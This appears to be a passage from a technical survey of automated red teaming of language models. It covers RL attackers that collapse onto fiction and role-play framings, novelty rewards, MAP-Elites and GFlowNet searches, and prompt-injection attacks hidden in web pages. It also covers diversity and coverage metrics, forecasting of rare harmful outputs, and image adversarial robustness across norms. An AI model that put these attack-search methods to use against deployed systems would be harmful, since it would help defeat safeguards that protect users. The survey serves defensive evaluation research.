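Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/σ

Suppose 4 of 16 attacks succeed, and each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of A = 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training makes the four successes more likely whether they are four different ideas or four copies of one. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender in alternation, with separate rewards for attack success and prompt quality, and the attacker still settled on a narrow set of framings.

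Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the effect in three training runs that rewarded only success. The average distance in meaning between attacks on the same request fell by 37% to 39%, while the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% at the end.

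The size of the loss of variety is uncertain, partly because the attacks also became longer, and the program that measures distance tends to rate longer texts as more similar. Among attacks of similar length, the loss was smaller, between 28% and 32%. Results also differed between runs, with the leading family of attacks accounting for 79% of successes in one and 32% in another.

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava then examined why attacks become less varied during training. Halfway through training, an attacker facing a fixed defender had kept only 50% of its original variety, compared with 89% for one whose defender was also learning. Defender updates therefore delayed the narrowing, which counts against the explanation that the defender causes it by learning to block all but a few attacks. Attacks that resembled earlier successes were 10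 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than those that resembled earlier failures, so rewarding success favours attacks similar to those that have already worked. Each condition had only one run, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the differences.

### Rewarding novelty, filling a grid and assigning goals

Hong and colleagues changed the objective so that repeating an attack costs the attacker something:

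max over π of E[ R(y) − β · D_KL(π‖π₀) − λ_E · log π(x) + Σᵢ λᵢBᵢ(x) ]

R(y) is the harm score of the reply, and D_KL is the penalty for diverging from the original model. The third term rewards randomness. The Bᵢ terms reward novelty, one by penalising phrases shared with earlier prompts and the other by penalising similarity to them in meaning. The weights λ set how much each term matters.

Unlike the randomness term, the novelty terms use a record of past prompts. An attacker that picks at random among ten known attacks might never try an eleventh. In Hong and colleagues' tests, novelty rewards increased variety without lowering the success rate, and sometimes raised it.

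Their attacker, with only 137 million parameters, found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from LLaMA2-7b-chat, a safety-trained model that had produced no toxic replies in its developers' test. However, a classifier labelled the replies as toxic, and the four in the paper's main table are more strange than hateful. In one, the model denies that college football is a real activity, and the classifier gives that reply a 51% chance of being toxic.

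Samvelyan and colleagues took a different approach with MAP-Elites, an evolutionary method that keeps the best solution for each combination of chosen features. Let d(x) be the features of prompt x and f(x) its effectiveness. For every combination z, the search looks for

max f(x) among prompts with d(x) = z

One search method uses a grid of ten categories of harm and ten styles of attack, and keeps one prompt in each of the 100 cells. Suppose the search takes the prompt for criminal planning through role play and chooses the cell for fraud through misspellings as its destination. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, and the target model replies to it. A judge compares that reply with the reply to the prompt already in the cell, and the search keeps the prompt that drew the more harmful reply. The search more often chooses destinations where the current prompt is weak.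 A very effective attack in one cell can't replace the prompts in other cells unless it is rewritten to fit them.

After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against two Llama models and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. A full grid doesn't guarantee variety, because one prompt can fit several cells. The search therefore rejected rewrites that were too similar to the original. Removing this filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99%. But a score for shared phrases also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale of 0 to 1, because the search reused the same effective prompts in different cells.

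The grid also covers only the styles its designers listed. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids a fixed list by grouping prompts by how similar their text is. This lets unforeseen groups form, but the groups may differ more in wording than in tactics.

At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, separated the choice of goals from the search for attacks. A language model first writes many specific goals, each with its own test of success, or extracts them from existing data. The attacker then makes several attempts at each goal and earns more for attempts that differ from its earlier ones. The total reward is a product:

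R = R_success × R_example × R_diversity × R_length

R_example rewards a first attempt that stays close to a sample attack on the goal, and R_length discourages padding. Multiplying the reward terms stops the attacker from neglecting any one of them. An attack that scores 1.0 for success and 0.2 for diversity has a higher sum than one that scores 0.5 and 0.6, but a lower product (0.2 against 0.3).

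They also found that attacks with different goals could follow the same pattern. In one version, they therefore removed the part of each attack's numerical representation that reflects its goal and rewarded differences in what remained, which they call style. The table shows results against GPT-4 Turbo, with higher diversity scores meaning more varied attacks:

| Attacker | Unsafe replies | Assigned goal achieved | Diversity | Diversity of style |
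|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, one example in the prompt | 1% | not reported | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty reward of Hong and colleagues | 69% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goals, trained on one attempt | 89% | 15% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Goals, trained on several attempts | 86% | 3% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, rewarded for new styles | 79% | 3% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

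Training on several attempts made the attacks much more varied than rewarding success alone did, though success fell modestly. But the attacker mostly did not learn to pursue the goals it was given. It learned instead to satisfy a general detector of unsafe text, which supplied part of its reward. Results with the novelty reward varied widely between runs, and Beutel and colleagues report that the attacks it produced looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their higher diversity score.

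Goals worked better in a second task, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or another program's output. Success in this task meant only that the target carried out the assigned goal. The trained attackers succeeded 32% to 42% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained one, and their attacks were nearly as varied.

### Newer searches

A second weakness of the randomness term is that an attacker can phrase one idea in thousands of ways, so unpredictable wording doesn't guarantee varied strategies. In 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two recent techniques that keep a model's choice of words unpredictable. One slightly improved variety but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. The team suggests rewarding new strategies instead. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) rewarded attacks for differing in meaning from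 a reference set. This made attacks more varied and more successful on unfamiliar kinds of request but slightly worse on familiar ones, and with some settings training failed completely.

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, change the aim from maximising reward to sampling in proportion to it. In the earlier example, the attack that works 90% of the time would get 53% of the attempts and the other 47%. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, train the attacker on pairs of prompts, minimising

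[ log(π(x₁)/π(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂)) ]²

The attacker should write prompts in proportion to their reward, so a prompt with a reward of 0.9 should appear three times as often as one with a reward of 0.3. Earlier versions had to estimate the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts, which made training unstable. Comparing prompts in pairs cancels that sum. The number of unique attacks rose from 17 to 134, with a success rate of 92%.

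Proportional sampling has its own limitation because it treats every wording as a separate prompt. A tactic with a thousand effective wordings will get about a hundred times as many attempts as one with ten. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found in *Active Attacks* that an ordinary GFlowNet concentrated on attacks that were easy to find. They give three near-identical requests for a person's address as an example.

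Their remedy is to periodically fine-tune the target to refuse the attacks found so far, so that those attacks stop earning rewards, and to restart the attacker from its original parameters. The resulting attacker succeeded 31.28% of the time against a target trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks, while the ordinary attacker succeeded 0.07% of the time against a target trained on the new attacker's attacks. The method took 6% more computation. In Tava's experiments, updating the defender only delayed the narrowing, but those attackers never restarted, which may explain part of the difference.

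GPT-4.1, released in 2025, is the strongest target in these newer comparisons. Most of the others are open models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, so the success rates are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

### Robustness to attacks left out of training

Training on varied attacks can make a model much more resistant to new attacks from the same source. Samvelyan and colleagues ran their search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, fine-tuned the model to refuse the prompts from 12 runs, and tested it on the prompts from the other three. The success rate of those unseen prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, and that of a different automated attack fell from 14% to zero. The model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

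But when they ran the search again on the fine-tuned model, 39% of the new prompts worked. The 0.3% measures resistance only to attacks aimed at the old model, not to an attacker who adapts to the new one. The defended Go programs had the same weakness.

Yun and colleagues compared several sources of training attacks. They fine-tuned four small models on each source and tested them against attacks from various methods. The models resisted 39.6% of attacks before training and the following shares afterwards:

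| Source of training attacks | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning | 81.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty reward | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet with a changing target | 99.7% |

The novelty reward made almost no difference here, while the two methods designed to sample many kinds of attack did much better. Even the best figure may not hold outside this test, because the same classifier rewarded the attackers and scored the defences.

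The defender that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained against their narrow attacker improved unevenly. The success rate of harmful requests fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, a standard test set, and from 23.7% to 1.7% on another, WildGuardTest. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks in a different style, it fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. They suggest that the attacker's lack of variety may be the reason, but they did not test this by training a defender against a more varied attacker. An earlier method with a different training algorithm had a lower success rate on DAN, 10.3%.

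Training against a narrow attacker may be enough if it finds the tactics that other attackers also use. *CHASE* (2026) trained a defender on attacks that reinforcement learning found without templates, and the defender also resisted other families of attack. The paper attributes this to the attacker settling on a few framings that are common in jailbreaks, such as fiction, role play and games. The defender then refused many harmless requests that used the same framings.

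Adding harmless requests to the training data reduces this problem but may not remove it. Bullwinkel and colleagues added such requests and rewarded the defender for answering them helpfully. Before training, the model answered 99.2% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. After training against a small attacker, it answered 95.6%. Training against a larger attacker made the model safer on all four sets of attacks but lowered the share it answered to 88.8%.

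## How can coverage and diversity be measured?

A developer who collects attacks to train or test a model needs to know which attacks are missing. Coverage is a share, so its value depends on what it is a share of. Suppose a search finds 92 working prompts, each in a different cell of a grid of 100 kinds of attack. The prompts cover 92% of the grid, almost none of all possible prompts, and an unknown share of the prompts that would work. The developer most wants to know the last share, but nobody can list every working prompt. Researchers therefore measure coverage of things they can list, such as the parts of a network or the cells of a grid, and hope that it reflects coverage of the working attacks.

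Measuring diversity doesn't require such a list, because it only involves comparing the attacks with one another. Diversity can be high while coverage is low. For example, a hundred attacks may differ greatly from one another but all be in English, leaving out every other language.

### Neurons that the tests activate

Software testers often measure the share of a program's lines that their tests run, since a test can't reveal a fault in a line it never reaches. This doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, where every neuron computes a value for every input. *DeepXplore* (2017), which describes a tool for testing image classifiers and similar networks, introduced neuron coverage as a substitute. It counts the neurons that become active enough:

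neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test input) / (all neurons)

The outputs are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each layer. Coverage then depends on the threshold t, and the definition does not specify which threshold to use. If four of a network's six neurons exceed 0 but only one exceeds 0.75, its coverage is 67% at the first threshold and 17% at the second. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found the same sensitivity in a ResNet, where sets of 100 ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures covered 95% of the neurons at t = 0, 27% at t = 0.2 and 1% at t = 0.75.

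DeepXplore alters inputs both to raise coverage and to make similar networks disagree. Its inputs reached about a third more coverage than the same number of random or adversarial ones. But *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the errors credited to high coverage in such studies more likely come from the part of the search that looks for errors.

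Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising coverage produces better tests. They took two standard attacks, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's, and added a term that rewards spreading activity evenly over the neurons of a layer. By varying the term's weight, they produced 2,095 sets of attacked pictures for eight networks, then compared each set's coverage with the attack's success rate. Of 64 correlations, only two were strongly positive and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also usually went with less realistic pictures, and only three results linked it strongly to a more even spread of wrong and right answers over the classes.

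The negative result is partly due to the method. The attack and the coverage term have to share the same small limit on pixel changes, and the average success rate fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its largest weight. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using neuron coverage as a search goal, but weaker evidence about sets that reach high coverage for other reasons, for example because they contain many kinds of picture.

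### Combinations of features in the data

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, ignore the classifier and measure how much of the data a test set represents. They train a VAE on the classifier's training data and use it to turn each picture into a short code. The measurement then has four steps:

1. Discard test pictures that don't resemble the training data.
2. Encode the rest, and ignore any number in the code that hardly varies between pictures.
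3. Divide the range of each remaining number into m intervals that should be equally common, and treat each interval as a feature.
4. Count the combinations of t features that occur in at least one picture.

If k numbers remain, the denominator is

(k choose t) · mᵗ

less any combinations that are too improbable to count. Dola and colleagues give an example with simple white shapes on a black background, where k = 5 and m = 4. Single features (t = 1) make a denominator of 20. Of four test pictures, one was entirely black and was discarded, and the other three covered 11 features, or 55%. Two more pictures, built to contain the missing features, would bring coverage to 100%. The result looks very different for combinations of three features. There are 640 of these and each picture contains ten, so the same five pictures could cover at most 50, or 8%.

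The measure responds to variety. Dola and colleagues compared adding pictures with a new feature, such as a new shape or size, to adding about nine times as many pictures without a new feature. The smaller, more varied set raised coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons. Most of the exceptions probably involved rotation, because a square turned by 90 degrees is the same picture.

Their evidence that coverage predicts errors is much weaker. They built sequences of 20 test sets and found a rank correlation of at least 0.99 between coverage and the number of misclassified pictures. (Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the orderings given by two quantities match.) But each set contained all of the previous one plus more pictures, so neither coverage nor the number of errors could fall. Larger sets naturally contain more errors, and any two quantities that rise at every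 step have a rank correlation of 1. A fair test would compare sets of equal size.

The denominator also has the same gaps as the training data because, as *TEASMA* (2023) points out, the measure counts only inputs that follow the training distribution. If a classifier learned from photographs, a test set could reach 100% without any drawings, because the first step would discard them. The percentage also depends on choices unrelated to the tests. Dola and colleagues chose 20 intervals so that no standard test set would exceed 80%. For CIFAR-10, different VAEs kept between 11 and 63 numbers, so their percentages have different denominators.

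### How different the attacks are from one another

The simplest measure of diversity is the average dissimilarity between pairs of attacks, computed from embeddings, which represent each attack as a list of numbers. Tava used an average of this kind to track red-teaming models that were losing variety. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, show that such averages become less sensitive as variety increases. If a set contains n equally common and wholly different kinds of attack, and the average includes each attack paired with itself, the average dissimilarity is 1 − 1/n. Doubling the number of kinds from 50 to 100 raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99.

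Geometric diversity uses volume instead. If each row of a matrix V is the embedding of one input, then

G = det(V Vᵀ)

is the squared volume of the box with slanted sides that the embeddings span. For two embeddings of length 1 at an angle θ, G is sin²θ. It is 1 when they are at right angles, 0.25 at 30 degrees and 0 when they are identical. A single duplicate therefore reduces the diversity of the whole set to zero. The same happens if the set has more members than the embedding has numbers.

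Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, compared the geometric diversity of test sets with the number of distinct faults each set reveals. They grouped each network's misclassified pictures by visual features, true label and wrong label, and counted each group as one fault, because many errors may share one cause. For one CIFAR-10 network, 2,880 errors formed 187 groups.

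To check the groups, they retrained that network on 85% of one group at a time. On average, it then correctly classified 67% of the rest of that group, but only 28% of the pictures in other groups. It had previously misclassified all of these pictures. So the groups are related to real causes of error, though some causes span several groups.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues then drew 60 random test sets at each of several sizes from 100 to 1,000 pictures. Comparing sets of equal size avoids the problem with nested sets. Across four pairs of network and dataset, the rank correlation between geometric diversity and the number of faults was between 0.25 and 0.39. For neuron coverage, it was between −0.22 and 0.29 and was statistically significant in only two of 20 cases.

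Geometric diversity is the better guide, but the squared correlations suggest that it accounts for only about 6% to 15% of the variation in how the sets rank. One possible objection is that the same visual features define both the diversity and the faults. To check this, the team grouped all the test pictures, including correctly classified ones, and found that sets covering more groups did not contain more faults. The pictures were ordinary test data, so the result may not hold for attacks.

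### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng's own measure, the Vendi score, estimates the effective number of different items in a set. It starts from a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and 0 for wholly different ones. The similarities between n items form a matrix K. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

VS = exp( −Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ )

The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can be read as the shares of separate kinds. The sum is the entropy of these shares, which ecologists use in the same way to count the effective number of species.

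Take two identical attacks and one that is wholly different:

K = [1 1 0; 1 1 0; 0 0 1]

The eigenvalues of K/3 are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The entropy is −(2/3) log(2/3) − (1/3) log(1/3) = 0.637, so the score is exp(0.637), or about 1.9. This is equivalent to 1.9 different attacks, slightly under two because one kind is more common. Adding another copy of the common attack would lower the score to about 1.75, while adding a third kind would raise it.

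The score also registers whether features vary independently. Suppose each attack has a topic and a style, and two attacks have a similarity of 1 if they share both, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. Four attacks might combine two topics and two styles in every possible way, or they might use one style for each topic and repeat both attacks. The average distance is the same for both sets, but the Vendi score is higher for the first:

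| Set of attacks | Average dissimilarity | Determinant of K | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical, one different | 0.44 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Two topics, each with its own style, two copies of each | 0.50 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Two topics and two styles in every combination | 0.50 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Ten wholly different | 0.90 | 1 | 10 |
| A hundred wholly different | 0.99 | 1 | 100 |

The determinant of the similarity matrix equals geometric diversity when the similarities come from embeddings of length 1. It is the same for ten completely dissimilar attacks as for a hundred, so it is useful only for comparing sets of the same size.

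*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds versions that weight rare and common items differently. The version that most favours common items is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, which is 1.5 for the three attacks above and falls quickly as duplicates accumulate. As more weight goes to rare items, the score approaches the number of nonzero eigenvalues, here 2, however rare each kind is. The paper recommends a version near this second extreme for measuring diversity and the first for detecting duplicates. For red teaming, favouring rare items is probably more useful, since a developer wants to hear about an attack even if the search found it only once.

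All these scores depend on the similarity function. If the two identical attacks were instead rewordings of each other, with an embedding similarity of 0.8, the score for the three attacks would rise from 1.9 to 2.3, although the attacker still had only two ideas. If the embedding mostly reflects wording, a thousand versions of one trick could score as highly diverse. A high score also doesn't mean that the attacks work or that they cover much. Friedman and Dieng found that even GANs that produced every class in a labelled dataset could be less diverse than the dataset itself. Such a GAN has complete coverage when coverage is measured as the share of classes produced, but it still leaves out much of the variety within them.

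### Cells in a grid

The share of filled cells in a grid of attack kinds, which MAP-Elites tries to maximise, is easier to interpret. An empty cell shows a developer that the search has found no attack combining, say, fraud with role play. But the percentage depends on how the grid is drawn. The 92 prompts fill 92 of the 100 cells in a grid of ten harms by ten styles. Merging the styles in pairs leaves 50 cells, and the same prompts fill at least 46 of them. If ten languages are added to the original grid as a third dimension, it has 1,000 cells, and the 92 prompts, all in English, fill 9.2%.

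A cell may also be empty because the model resists every attack of that kind, because the search was too weak to find one that works, or because the combination makes no sense. Dola and colleagues could remove improbable combinations from their denominator because they knew the approximate distribution of the codes. Nobody has such a distribution for attacks on language models. The grid is therefore more useful for choosing where to search next than for measuring how much remains to be found.

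### Estimating what the search missed

How often a search finds the same kinds of attack gives some information about the kinds it hasn't found. Suppose a search produces 1,000 successful attacks, and people sort them into kinds. If almost every kind turns up many times, the search has probably found most of the kinds it can find. If many kinds turn up only once, it has probably missed others by chance.

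The Good–Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, makes this precise:

chance that the next success is of a new kind ≈ n₁/n

where n is the number of successes and n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If 12 of the 1,000 attacks are the only one of their kind, the estimate is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. To see why, set aside each attack in turn and ask whether its kind appears among the other 999. The answer is no for exactly 12 of them. Since the attacks are independent draws from the same source, the next one should be new about as often as these were.

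The rule estimates how often new kinds will appear, not how many there are or how harmful they would be. The missing 1.2% could be one kind or a thousand. The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the attacks. If they group all role play together, fewer attacks will be the only one of their kind, and the estimate will fall even though the search hasn't changed.

The most serious limitation is that the rule assumes the attacker keeps sampling in the same way. If the developer blocks every kind of attack found so far, all further successes will be of new kinds, so the true figure is 100%, not 1.2%. The same happens if an attacker reads a published list of known attacks and avoids them. The rule can also be badly wrong about other attackers. A red-teaming model that has settled on three framings may produce 1,000 successes, none of which is the only one of its kind. The estimate is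 then zero, which is roughly right for that model but does not measure what a different one would find.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

More attempts find worse failures, even when the tactics stay the same. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict these failures from tests too small to contain them. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses once may work on the thousandth try. The paper defines a prompt's elicitation probability p as the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A test that records only "refused" for each of 100 prompts leaves out these probabilities.

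Jones and colleagues look at how the highest values of p grow with the number of prompts. They convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. Under fairly general conditions, the theory of extreme values allows only three patterns for the highest values in a large sample. The team assumes one of them, the Gumbel pattern, in which the score of the most dangerous prompt in n increases roughly in a straight line with log n. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

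Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −log p by the same factor, where p is the probability that the most dangerous prompt works. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 works once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the most dangerous in 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). −log p has then shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by a third again gives a forecast of 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, for 10,000 prompts, and once more gives 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%, for 100,000.

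To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when 900 prompts were used to forecast 90,000. The average error was larger, about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, had an average error of about a factor of 250. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

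These tests mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate directly. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled hundreds of replies per prompt and checked whether each one contained a telltale word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half. Sampling so many replies takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the compute needed with importance sampling, which steers the model towards harmful replies, then corrects the estimate for the steering.

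A developer may also want the chance that at least one of n prompts succeeds when each is tried once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance that at least one prompt succeeds can be high even if each prompt rarely works. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 63%.

Like the Good–Turing rule, the method is limited mainly by its assumption that the prompts in use come from the same source as those in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model. They also tested the method only up to 500,000 prompts, while widely used models answer billions of queries a day. The forecasts are best suited to ordinary use, where a beta test can supply a fair sample of what people will ask. They are closer to a lower limit on the risk when an attacker learns from each refusal.

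### The share of a neighbourhood and its worst point

The difference between chance and choice also matters for small perturbations. Robust accuracy asks whether any point in the ε-ball around a picture fools the classifier. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a random change leaves the answer correct:

PR(x, ε) = P( f(x + δ) = y )

where δ is drawn at random from changes of size up to ε. One minus this number is the share of the neighbourhood that the classifier gets wrong.

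Suppose that share is one in a million. The picture's probabilistic robustness is then 99.9999%, but the picture still counts as a failure in the worst case. A thousand random changes would have only a 0.1% chance of including an error, while PGD might find one in a few steps because it follows the gradient. Passing a random test is therefore weak evidence that a model can withstand an attacker. If 1,000 random changes cause no errors, a tester can be 95% confident that the misclassified share is below 0.3%, but an attacker could still find errors within a share that small.

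Probabilistic robustness is the more useful number when nobody chooses the change, as with noise in a camera's sensor. If a camera photographed the same sign a million times, the noise would cause about one error, and a manufacturer could weigh that risk against others. But the share of the neighbourhood that is measured depends on the kind of noise. It is different under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise, which makes small changes more common than large ones.

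*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on robustness to random noise (probabilistic robustness) and to deliberate attacks (worst-case robustness), using 229 networks and seven datasets. In most cases, adversarial training improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose, and it improved worst-case robustness too. The specialised methods kept higher accuracy on unaltered pictures but gave much less protection against deliberate attacks.

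## Do defences built for small perturbations withstand other inputs?

A classifier can resist attacks under one norm and fail completely under another. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST classifier against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, an ℓ∞ limit. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite tests by Schott and colleagues in which this classifier's accuracy fell to 35% under ℓ2 attacks and to 0% under ℓ0 attacks, which change only a few pixels but can change each by any amount.

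On MNIST, rounding each pixel to black or white undoes ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 almost everywhere in a digit, but it doesn't undo an ℓ0 attack that turns a few black pixels fully white. Schott and colleagues' own classifiers had a similar problem. One kept 80% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks but only 8% under ℓ∞ attacks. In a version that first rounded the pixels, accuracy rose to 77% under ℓ∞ attacks but fell to 39% under ℓ2 attacks.

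Schott and colleagues said that Mądry and colleagues' defence "overfits" to the ℓ∞ norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell disagree. They argue that the classifier did exactly what it was trained to do, because the best boundary between two classes under ℓ∞ can differ from the best one under ℓ2.

### Two concentric spheres

Their Theorem 1 shows this with two classes that lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 3 in an n-dimensional input space. Under ℓ2, the best boundary is the sphere of radius 2, which is at distance 1 from each class.

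Under ℓ∞, a ball is a cube. To find a point on the ℓ∞ boundary, rest a cube on the north pole of the inner sphere and enlarge it until its upper corners touch the outer sphere. If the cube's half-width is then Δ, its centre is exactly Δ from both classes under ℓ∞, so the boundary passes through it. The corners are at (Δ, …, Δ, 1 + 2Δ), and their distance from the origin must be 3:

(n − 1)Δ² + (1 + 2Δ)² = 9

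The solution is 0.93 for n = 2, 0.26 for n = 100 and 0.05 for n = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image. It shrinks because, in many dimensions, even a small cube has corners far from its centre. The centre is directly above the pole, so for n = 3,072 an ℓ2 attacker who starts at the pole needs a change of only 0.05 to reach the ℓ∞ boundary, compared with 1 for the sphere of radius 2. In general, the ℓ2 robustness of the ℓ∞ boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained networks on the spheres with a certified ℓ∞ method, and the networks became less robust to ℓ2 attacks as the dimension rose.

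They conclude that, in general, no boundary can be optimal under every norm, but the spheres example does not prove this. Along the diagonals, the two classes are only 2/√n apart under ℓ∞, so no boundary can be more than 1/√n from both. The sphere of radius 2 achieves this distance everywhere, so it is optimal under both norms if robustness means the smallest change that causes an error. The theorem shows that a classifier loses ℓ2 robustness if it learns the ℓ∞ boundary, but in this example it could have learned the sphere of radius 2 instead.

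### A task where the conflict is unavoidable

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) describes a task with no such solution. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals y, and d weak features. Each weak feature is random, with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is proportional to 1/√d.

Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The faint features of a +1 input add up to 300 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of their sum gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can lower the average sum to −300, but can hardly affect the strong feature. The ℓ1 norm limits the total size of the changes. With an ℓ1 limit of 2, an attacker can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can move the sum of the faint features by at most 2.

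A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore resists the ℓ∞ attacker but fails against the ℓ1 attacker, and one that uses the sum does the reverse. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than guessing. After the ℓ∞ attack, a +1 input usually has a strong feature of +1 and faint features that average −0.03. A −1 input has the same distribution after the ℓ1 attack, so any label the classifier gives such an input will be wrong for one of the two classes.

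They proved a similar result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the faint ones. This agrees with Engstrom and colleagues' tests on MNIST, where ℓ∞ training made networks more vulnerable to rotations and shifts.

The conflict is usually much milder on real pictures. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on several kinds of attack at once, using either all the attacks on each picture or only the most damaging one. The error rates of these networks were usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than those of networks trained for a single kind. The exception was MNIST, where separate networks can resist ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, but a network trained for all three kept only about 50% accuracy. Part of the problem was gradient masking, in which a network's gradients stop pointing towards its errors but the errors remain. The network seemed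 to resist ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks until Tramèr and Boneh used attacks that need no gradients.

Training for each kind of attack separately also leaves open what happens when an attacker mixes them. Suppose the attacker spends a share β of the allowed change on one norm and the rest on another. If the full attacks would lower a linear classifier's score by h₁ and h₂, the mixture lowers it by

βh₁ + (1 − β)h₂

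which is never more than the larger of the two. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 behaved in much the same way. But a mixture of ℓ∞ noise and rotation was stronger than either alone, so a defender who has dealt with both may still be vulnerable to the combination.

In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the conflict between norms by training separate copies of a network, for instance one for ℓ∞ attacks and one for ℓ2 attacks. They keep a running average of the copies' parameters and periodically restart every copy from it. They report a better balance between the norms than earlier methods achieved, but the trade-off remains.

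### The baseline on RobustBench

Most defences still target perturbations measured in one norm and capped at one size, and they have improved slowly at that task. For CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, the best robust accuracy rose from 66.56% in 2021, as listed by Croce and colleagues, to 75.28% in 2026, according to Bunzel. For ImageNet at 4/255, the web-trained version of CLIP reached 60.0% in its developers' own tests, not on a leaderboard.

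These scores hold only for the chosen limit. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked defences at other values of ε. Under ℓ2, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places, and under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two. One network may be more accurate than another against tiny changes but less accurate against slightly larger ones, so Scionis and colleagues compare curves of accuracy against ε. They also note that no available benchmark covers sparse attacks, which change a few pixels a great deal. Attacks of this kind reduced the MNIST classifier to 0%.

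### Attacks that no norm describes

An early version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) tested whether training on small perturbations helps against other kinds of attack. It used 100 ImageNet classes and scored each network's robustness to each attack, with higher scores better. The last column below averages the scores for six attacks that the networks were not trained against: ℓ1 changes, warping, JPEG artefacts, fog, snow and striped noise.

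| ℓ∞ limit in training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score against ℓ∞ attacks | Average score against six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
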